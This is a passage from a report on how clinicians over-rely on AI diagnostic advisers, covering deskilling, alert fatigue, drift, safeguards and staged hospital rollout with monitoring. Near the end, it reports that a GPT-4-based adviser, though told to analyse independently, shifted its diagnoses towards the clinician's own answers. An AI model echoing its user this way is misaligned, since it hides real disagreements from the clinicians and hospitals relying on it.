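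The little evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, which the investigators attributed to habits formed by frequent alerts. With 6,000 patients, the difference in detection is statistically clear, but with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good trainee could account for much of it.

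Other trials measure how much AI helps trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with AI had a detection rate 13 points higher than trainees without it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also improved with AI. After it was removed, their results were no better than at the start, once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done most of the procedures. These doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial could not show what happens to beginners.

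Colonoscopy software may teach trainees unusually well. It marks a spot, the trainee looks, and the laboratory later reports whether the growth was an adenoma. An AI that estimates tumour cell percentage gives the answer, so a trainee who accepts it gets no practice at estimating and usually no correction. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial that fits this concern. The AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested what they had learned. Those with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The same thing may happen to pathology trainees, but that is a guess.

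Never-skilling would also weaken the clinician's check on the AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, warns that people who learn only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. Nan Liu, a researcher in Singapore whom Cottingham interviewed, wants students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. Van de Sande and colleagues want qualified staff to have regular sessions with the AI switched off. Both ideas are sensible, but none of the studies described here tested them.

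### Alert fatigue

Checking an alert takes time, and if most checks turn up nothing, a clinician will reasonably start to skip some. She can't tell which alerts are false without checking them, so she will also skip some true ones.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned staff that a patient might have sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that it flagged only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model would have flagged about 22 of those and raised about 159 false alarms. Staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they dismissed half of the alerts without looking, the alerts would lead them to assess about 11 of the 66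 patients with sepsis.

Hospitals often track alert fatigue through the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject. This rate means little unless the hospital also knows how often the alerts are right. Staff who rejected 88% of the sepsis alerts might have judged every patient correctly or clicked through nearly all the alerts without reading them.

Two deployments described earlier show that a lower override rate can be more worrying than a higher one. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists overrode more than half of the alerts that questioned their reading of a mammogram as normal. Most of these overrides were probably right, because even among the alerts the radiologists accepted, fewer than one woman in five had cancer. In the trial at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, clinicians completely ignored only 23% of a sample of serious alerts, but a panel judged 92% of the alerts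 safe and appropriate, so ignoring one was more likely to be a mistake.

An override rate from a single period also can't show fatigue, where clinicians respond less as they see more alerts. In the conference abstract *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change over the working day in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%, so detection was higher with AI only in the first three patients.

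Ordinary tiredness should have reduced unaided detection too, so alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the investigators did not record whether doctors ignored the marks on the screen. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. Detection changed by 11.5 points more with AI than without it, which is about 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the finding holds up, the software would help least at the end of a long list, which is bad news for hospitals that buy AI to support tired staff.

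Fatigue is not inevitable, since Penda's clinicians left fewer serious alerts unresolved as the months went on.

### Performance drift

Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. An image model learns from particular patients' slides, stained and scanned in particular laboratories. If a hospital replaces its scanner, buys stain from another supplier or begins to receive different patients, the new images may no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. The resulting decline in accuracy is called performance drift. The Ingolstadt team's tumour cell model had a similar problem with images from collections it had not learned from.

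A change in patients can make a tool's flags less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the tool in the prostate service from the first section has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If doctors start to biopsy more low-risk men and the share with cancer falls from 60% to 30%, the share of flags that are right falls from 93% to 80%. A pathologist who had learned that flags are almost always right, and kept accepting them, would now be wrong about one in five.

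A loss of sensitivity is harder to notice. Suppose a new scanner lowers the tool's sensitivity from 95% to 85% and nothing else changes.

| Out of 10,000 prostate biopsies (60% cancer) | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 5,700 | 5,100 |
| False alarms | 400 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Cancers the tool clears | 300 | 900 |
| Share of cleared cases with cancer | 7.7% | 20% |

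A pathologist who examines every flagged case but only glances at the cleared ones would notice almost nothing, because the flags are nearly as reliable as before. But the cleared cases now contain three times as many cancers, and only someone who still searched those slides properly would find them. Otherwise they would be found when patients returned with symptoms, perhaps years later, and nobody might connect them with the scanner.

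The department's own statistics could be falsely reassuring. If a hospital scores the software against final reports that the AI has influenced, as Articulate Pro did, the results can look good even when both the software and the reports are wrong. One warning sign would be the share of cases the tool flags, which in the example would be 55% instead of 61%, but the department would have to track it.

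Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a state of mind in which the user wrongly assumes that the system is running smoothly and stops looking for problems. They regard it as partly learned carelessness and argue that experts are no better protected than beginners.

The sepsis model is a documented case of unrecognised failure. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell that it was missing two-thirds of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the model as an example of drift, but a single evaluation can't show that the model was ever better. This case shows that a poor system can stay in use for a long time without anyone noticing. We can fairly safely infer that the same would happen after a change of scanner or stain.

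### Dependence on the software

A department can come to depend on its AI without deciding to replace anybody, by leaving a vacancy unfilled because the remaining staff seem to be coping. Tight budgets already encourage this, as the recruitment freezes in UK radiology departments show. The harm would appear when the software stopped working, because there might be too few staff to do the work without it. This is an inference, since none of the studies described here followed a department that had cut posts and then lost its AI.

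In MASAI, a breast screening trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, so a unit that had cut its reading capacity to match would need about 80% more readings to go back to two radiologists per mammogram. If all the women in the trial had been in the AI group, returning to double reading would have taken roughly 12 extra hours a week, at the 39 seconds per normal mammogram that PRAIM recorded, which is manageable for a short outage. Screening mammograms can usually wait a few days, but an emergency department that depended on AI as much would be in trouble within the hour, because scans for suspected stroke can't wait.

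Losing the AI permanently is harder to absorb than an outage. A supplier might close, a regulator might withdraw its approval, or the hospital might discover drift and switch the software off. The department would then need experienced readers permanently, and it could not train them quickly. If many hospitals used the same product, they would all be trying to hire at once. A unit that had also stopped training juniors, because the AI had removed the need for them, would have nobody to promote.

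Deskilling would make this worse. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI) for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is different from pathology, but a decade of use is closer to what hospitals are planning than the three months in Poland. After that long, the remaining pathologists might need more time per case than before the AI arrived, which would leave the department short of more people than it had originally saved.

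## Which safeguards help a clinician catch a wrong suggestion?

Hospitals and software companies have several ways to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. They can ask clinicians to record their own judgement first, show the reasons for a suggestion, display how confident the model is, or hide suggestions that are probably wrong. Most of these take time, which is what departments buying AI are short of. A fair comparison therefore needs both the errors a safeguard prevents and the time it uses:

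time per error prevented = extra time per case ÷ (share of cases with wrong advice × fall in the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow)

Under the timer in Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine experiment, answering before seeing the advice added 14 seconds per puzzle and cut agreement with flawed advice by 15 percentage points. If this safeguard worked equally well with the prostate tool from the first section, which is wrong in 7% of cases, preventing one error would take 14 ÷ (0.07 × 0.15) seconds, or about 22 minutes spread over 95 cases. In breast screening, the same tool would miss only three cancers in 10,000 mammograms, so preventing one missed cancer would take about 86 hours.

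### Recording a judgement first

A clinician who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can compare the two, and is less likely to use the suggestion as a starting point. Casu recommends that pathologists work this way. Answering first helped the online volunteers, but studies of clinicians are less encouraging.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half classified each sound first and could then change their answer. The team told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of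 the last ten.

On the last ten sounds, participants who recorded a judgement first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap is about 1.75 standard errors, which is weak evidence that recording first did harm, and the expected benefit did not appear. Participants' unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

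An AI that is wrong ten times in a row is an extreme case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested one whose advice was usually good. Seventy American clinicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those who started with an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 scored 85%, those who answered first and then saw the analysis scored 82%, and those with only the usual references scored 75%. The AI scored nearly 90% by itself.

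The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. They also took 57 seconds less per case, or 92 seconds less when the team left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. Recording first therefore has a drawback when the advice is good, because clinicians hold on to some of their own mistakes.

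### Forced pauses

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. Examples in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one. Clinicians can also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion.

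*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported an early test of forcing steps with AI advice. The steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). The effect also depends on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced bias from AI recommendations, and they failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

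A compulsory ten-second pause on each of the 61,248 readings in the AI group of MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, would have taken 170 hours, about a third of the reading time that the AI saved. The pause also wouldn't ensure that a radiologist used the time to think, because a tired one can spend it waiting for the button to work.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, so the clinician can see whether the model responded to a lump or to something irrelevant. The most encouraging evidence for heatmaps comes from a mammography simulation led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and described by AuntMinnieEurope. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The team had moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories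 up or down by one step without telling them.

| Altered cases in which the wrong category swayed the radiologist | AI only | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| All six, AI shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| All six, AI shown after their own reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Least experienced, AI shown first | 41.7% | 20.0% |

Heatmaps roughly halved the number of biased decisions. Junior radiologists benefited most but were still swayed in one altered case in five, and even the most experienced radiologists were swayed in about one in six.

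The true effect is probably smaller. The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice and practised with the AI. The team's adjusted analysis gives an odds ratio of 0.56, which would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24% rather than 18%. The junior group had only two people, and the halving of their rate was a drop from 25 biased decisions to 12.

The way the team created the errors may also have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. They altered the category, but the heatmap presumably still came from the model's original analysis, so a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a model itself makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look well founded.

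Other studies of explanations give mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

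### Written explanations

A language model's explanation can be good even when its diagnosis is wrong. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from OpenAI's models. Higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining of the lung) for a synovial sarcoma. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

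The format of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

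| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Average length (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation shown with the wrong diagnosis was correct. The list of possible diagnoses did worst, although doctors learn to think in such lists to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for a sixth option because five feel complete.

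The paper also concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. It did help compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Much of the gain seems to have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists being somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. In an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It is therefore a good way to present advice but gives clinicians only weak protection when the advice is wrong.

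At 240 words a minute, a 189-word explanation takes 47 seconds to read and a 63-word one takes 16, so a radiologist with 40 scans would spend about 20 more minutes reading the longer explanations.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, that may explain why the results are so mixed. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. A heatmap can do this by pointing to one spot on an image, but a paragraph about a rare tumour often can't, because the reader has to know enough about the tumour to judge the paragraph.

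### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows clinicians which suggestions deserve a closer look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial of 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Everyone worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light showing confidence in each recommendation.

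Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light's colour. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss, although the trials used different models and physicians. The interval also includes a trivial benefit. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. The heart-sound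 experiment is a reason for caution about the accuracy figure, since a high one may make clinicians trust a failing tool.

The light depends on the average of the three models' ratings, so it may not turn red for a wrong recommendation even when one model rates it low. Suppose the usual accuracy is 85% and two of the models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%. The third has to rate it below 65% to bring the average under 85% and turn the light red. If it gives 70%, the average is 87% and the light is orange.

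If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be orange or green, and the physician will see a wrong recommendation that appears to have independent support. How often this happens depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. If each model missed 20% of wrong recommendations, all three would miss the same one 0.8% of the time with unrelated failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and 20% of the time if they always failed on the same cases. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the true figure is probably well above 0.8%.

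The trial probably made shared errors rarer than they would be in a clinic. The investigators wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the models were checking mistakes they might never have made themselves. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own answer, and the other two models might have given the same one.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide a suggestion that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician, which researchers call deferral or selective prediction. Designers usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI.

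Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 American clinicians on written cases of patients with severe breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Where the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians who saw it chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. When the software hid the prediction and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician, they chose the right treatment about 55% of the time.

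Deferral recovered less than half of the loss. With deferral, clinicians also more often failed to treat a condition the patient had, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients.

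Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the software withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A hospital's software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would probably do worse, and it would leave some high-confidence mistakes on the screen. Deferral also saves no time on the cases left to the clinician, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

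Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked members of the public to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes withheld its advice at random, so that the advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because weighing each suggestion against their own view had become a burden. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. If clinicians behave similarly, consultants might pay more attention to a tool that advises rarely, while trainees might lose confidence in it.

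### Training and planted test cases

Training adds no time to individual cases, which makes it attractive to busy departments. But planted errors misled even trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial.

Telling clinicians how well they work with the AI did not clearly help either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for cancer on 75 prostate MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. At least a month later, each radiologist saw figures for their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. They then read 100 scans with the prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they still did worse than the AI alone. A majority vote among radiologists with AI help could beat the AI, but it needs at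 least three readers per scan.

Both Casu and Pesapane's team want clinicians to practise on cases where the AI is wrong. This seems more promising than general instruction, because a pathologist who has seen the software mistake inflamed glands for cancer knows what to look for. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of practice.

A hospital could hide test cases in the normal worklist. Each would be an old case with a known diagnosis, shown with the AI's wrong suggestion, and the software would remove it before anyone sent a report. Clinicians would know that test cases exist but not which they are. The hospital could then measure how often each clinician notices the software's mistakes, which it can't do from routine records. The test cases might also keep clinicians alert, because wrong suggestions would no longer be so rare that checking feels pointless.

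A clinician's catch rate would be a rough measure unless there were many test cases. If a radiologist catches the wrong suggestion in 14 of 20 cases, her rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Reading 20 mammograms would take her about 20 minutes, but 20 sets of prostate biopsies could take a pathologist hours. Feedback on test cases would not eliminate over-reliance by itself, since the clinicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues received feedback after every case and still followed much of the wrong advice.

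### Which safeguards would survive a busy list?

Recording a judgement, pausing and reading an explanation take time on every case, and clinicians rarely see the benefit. In the example at the start of this section, recording a judgement first prevented one error in 95 cases. A pathologist with 40 cases left could save about nine minutes by skipping this step, and on two days out of three this would make no difference to any patient. On the third day it would, but she would probably not find out, so she would come to see the step as a waste of time.

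Clinicians sometimes drop demanding steps. One Articulate Pro hospital abandoned its second-read phase after 11 cases. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study of three radiology departments using AI. In two of them, radiologists stopped using the AI's results in their judgements because weighing them was too demanding.

Software can make a clinician complete a step, but it can't make her do it carefully. For example, a pathologist who has to enter a grade before seeing the AI's can enter the first one that comes to mind. The record would still show an independent judgement for every case, so managers might not notice that the safeguard had stopped working.

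Traffic lights and deferral take much less effort, so clinicians are more likely to keep using them when busy. But these safeguards work only if the software can detect its own mistakes, and it often assigns high confidence to the errors that most need catching.

Almost nobody has tested these safeguards under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that recording an answer before seeing the AI's still reduced agreement with flawed advice under a timer, but their participants were online volunteers. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists on a countdown an explanation in the form of coloured dots showing how the model had classified each cell. All the participants had the dots, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they helped. Pesapane's team suggests that haste may explain why heatmaps didn't prevent more errors, but they did not vary the time available. Qazi and colleagues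 allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, with or without the nudge, and Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit.

### Checking only the disagreements

A department can save time by checking only the cases where the clinician's recorded diagnosis and the AI's hidden result disagree, much as Articulate Pro did in its second-read phase. When the two match, the clinician signs the report without a further check.

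This design can't catch an error that the clinician and the AI both make. In an invented example, a pathologist and an AI judge only whether cancer is present in the same 1,000 biopsies, and each would be wrong on 100 of them.

| Out of 1,000 biopsies | Unrelated errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Only the pathologist wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 50 |
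| Disagreements to check | 180 | 100 |
| Pathologist's errors that nobody checks | 10 | 50 |

When the pathologist and the AI tend to make the same errors, their agreement rises from 82% to 90% and the department has fewer disagreements to check. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement, although five times as many errors would go unchecked.

Evidence from lung pathology suggests that shared errors are common. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In only 12 of the 93 had the pathologist been right without the AI. In the other 81, the unaided diagnosis was also wrong, though not necessarily in the same way.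 Checking for disagreement between the pathologist's own diagnosis and the AI's could have caught the 12, but it would have missed every case where the two errors matched. In those cases, the AI's agreement would also have falsely reassured the pathologist.

The check also fails if the AI receives the clinician's answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, and in 3% when the AI answered first. The software had been instructed to analyse each case independently, but its answers seem to have shifted towards the clinician's. To get real disagreements, a hospital has to run the AI on the case alone and store the result before the clinician enters anything.

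Checking a random sample of the agreed cases would not catch many shared errors. In the example above, a second look at 5% of the 900 agreed cases would take 45 extra readings and find two or three of the 50 errors. Rechecking agreed cases where the model's confidence is low would work better. In the earlier pathology experiment, where the AI and the pathologists missed the same cancers, all the shared errors came from six cases with low confidence scores. A rule that sent both disagreements and low-confidence agreements for checking would have flagged all six, but it would still miss any error shared by the pathologist and a confident model.

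## How can a hospital introduce an AI adviser safely and keep checking it?

A safeguard such as a traffic light or a second look at disagreements works better if the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can learn much of this before clinicians see any of the AI's suggestions. Published guidance, most of it from radiology, supports roughly the order below.

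| Step | What the hospital measures | Whose time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Current accuracy, turnaround time and extra tests | Clinical lead and managers |
| Test on local cases | Sensitivity and false alarms on stored cases | Specialists who confirm each diagnosis |
| Run silently | Disagreements with signed reports, software failures | Senior specialist who settles disagreements |
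| Second read | Changed reports, extra minutes per case | Every clinician who reports cases |
| Concurrent use | Unaided accuracy on a random sample of cases | Every clinician, for the sampled cases |
| Monitor | Missed cancers, flag rate, failed runs | Named monitoring lead and IT staff |
| Stop | Whether results have crossed a limit set in advance | Monitoring lead and clinical director |

Pathology laboratories have had less guidance on using AI. In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) wrote that no formal guidelines existed for checking machine learning tools. The College of American Pathologists was still preparing a guide to AI implementation in December 2025, according to Albert (2025).

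### Decide what the tool is for

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) asks departments to agree on what problem the AI should address, where in the patient's care it will act and who will use its output. Departments should also record how the service performs before the AI is introduced. For prostate biopsies, they could record the turnaround time, the share of cases with extra stains and the share of reports that a second pathologist changes.

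The College also wants departments to work out the effects of false alarms and missed cases before any occur. A missed case delays a report if the software only reorders the queue, but it could delay treatment by years if the software selects which slides go unread.

A department also needs to know which patients the tool is not for. The College's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which software moved abnormal head scans to the top of the reporting list. The software was not approved for children, so a child with bleeding in the brain waited several hours for a report. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but said nothing, assuming the software would flag it. The department kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list.

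### Test it on local cases

A regulator's approval doesn't prove that a tool works with a particular hospital's scanners, stains and patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test tools on cases that were not used to develop them and that reflect local patients and imaging methods.

A small test can overstate a tool's accuracy. If a tool finds all 30 cancers in a test set, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%, because a tool with 90% sensitivity has a 4% chance of finding all 30 (0.9 to the power of 30).

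A breast screening unit would take a long time to collect enough new cancers to test an AI adviser, so it should use known ones from its archive. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a local test set with more positive cases than the hospital would normally see. The hospital can use this set to measure sensitivity and specificity, but not positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence. The American College of Radiology has added a calculator to its online catalogue of AI products that estimates a product's errors from local prevalence.

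Archives are biased towards cancers that somebody found, so a fair test also needs cases that clinicians originally missed. The British college suggests taking earlier chest X-rays of patients who turned out to have lung cancer and checking whether the AI flags the ones that radiologists had cleared.

### Run it silently

In silent running, the software analyses live cases but clinicians don't see the results. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this shadow mode and recommends it as standard practice. Staff compare the AI's output with the signed reports, and a specialist reviews the disagreements.

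The College's 2026 guidance describes such an audit for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and proposes a measure called the enhanced detection rate:

enhanced detection rate = cases the AI found and the report missed ÷ all confirmed cases

Suppose the hospital confirms 100 collapsed lungs, the original reports mention 92, and the AI flagged five of the other eight. The rate is 5%, which is the most the AI could have added, since clinicians will dismiss some correct flags in live use. The audit can't count a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the AI missed unless later tests reveal it.

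The number of disagreements to review depends on the task. If nearly all the signed reports are correct, the results of the prostate tool from the first section will differ from about 18 of 250 biopsy reports. A tool that performed equally well on mammograms would differ from about 2,500 of 25,000 screening reports. PRAIM recorded a time of 67 seconds for each mammogram that its software did not tag as normal. At that rate, reviewing the 2,500 would take about 46 hours, so a screening unit might reasonably review a sample instead.

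Hospitals shouldn't skip silent running, in which the AI reads cases but clinicians don't see its advice, because it provides the last large set of reports that the AI has not influenced. Hospitals can also use disagreements between the AI and clinicians as training material, including false alarms and cancers the AI missed. But they can't learn from silent running how clinicians will react to the advice.

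### Begin with a second read

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic in the United States releases its own imaging software in stages. Engineers first check that the right scans reach the software and that results come back quickly enough. Volunteer radiologists then test it during normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the hospital releases it to everyone, usually starting at one site.

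For a diagnostic adviser, the live stage could begin with a second read, as Articulate Pro's did. Evidence is mixed on whether recording their own answer before seeing the AI's protects clinicians from wrong advice, but this step gives the hospital a record of what they would have concluded alone.

The hospital should decide in advance how many cases this stage will cover. A hospital that does 400 prostate biopsies a year would need more than seven months to collect 250 second reads. About 73 biopsies, or two months' work, would be enough to detect a tool whose sensitivity was 85% instead of the expected 95%. A small department might reasonably choose the smaller number.

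Moving to concurrent reading departs from the Royal College of Radiologists' advice to train users to interpret the image themselves before looking at the AI's findings. A hospital that wants the time savings could keep a partial safeguard by hiding the AI's output in a random sample of cases until the clinician has locked a report. Those patients would still get the AI's check, and the hospital would have a small set of independent readings.

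### How many cancers does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose a tool finds 95% of cancers and a change of scanner lowers this to 90%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90))² ≈ 150

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference between the two sensitivities is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small decline requires far more cancers than detecting a large one.

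| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cancers needed | Prostate biopsies (60% cancer) | Screening mammograms (0.6% cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 44 | 73 | 7,300 |
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 95% to 93% | 820 | 1,400 | 137,000 |

Among 150 cancers, the tool should miss seven or eight if its sensitivity is still 95%, and 15 if it has fallen to 90%. A hospital that raised the alarm at 13 misses would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of catching the decline, slightly below 80% because misses come in whole numbers.

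A prostate service can therefore detect a moderate decline within a year. The Malmö unit that read MASAI's mammograms handled about 5,000 women a month, so it would need five months to screen 25,000. It would then have to wait for the next screening round to learn about most of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

These checks assume that the hospital eventually learns about the cancers the AI missed. Suppose the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 90%, so that it flags 900 of 1,000 cancers. Pathologists, reassured by the lack of a flag, find only half of the other 100. The hospital knows about 950 cancers, of which the tool flagged 900, so its measured sensitivity is 94.7% and it appears not to have declined.

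Clinicians can check the AI by reading some of the cases it cleared, without knowing that it cleared them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. Where no radiologist normally reads these images, the hospital cannot make the usual comparisons between reports, and staff report too few incidents involving medical devices for incident reports to replace those comparisons.

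If an AI adviser's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, the share of its cleared prostate biopsies that contain cancer would rise from 7.7% to 14.3%. Detecting that change from cleared cases alone would require independent readings of about 124 of them. A hospital with 400 biopsies a year would have about 156 cleared cases. Sampling 5% of these would give eight readings a year, so detecting the fall would take about 16 years. Sampling half would shorten this to about 19 months. In breast screening, the same check would need some 24,000 independent readings, or about 260 hours at 39 seconds each.

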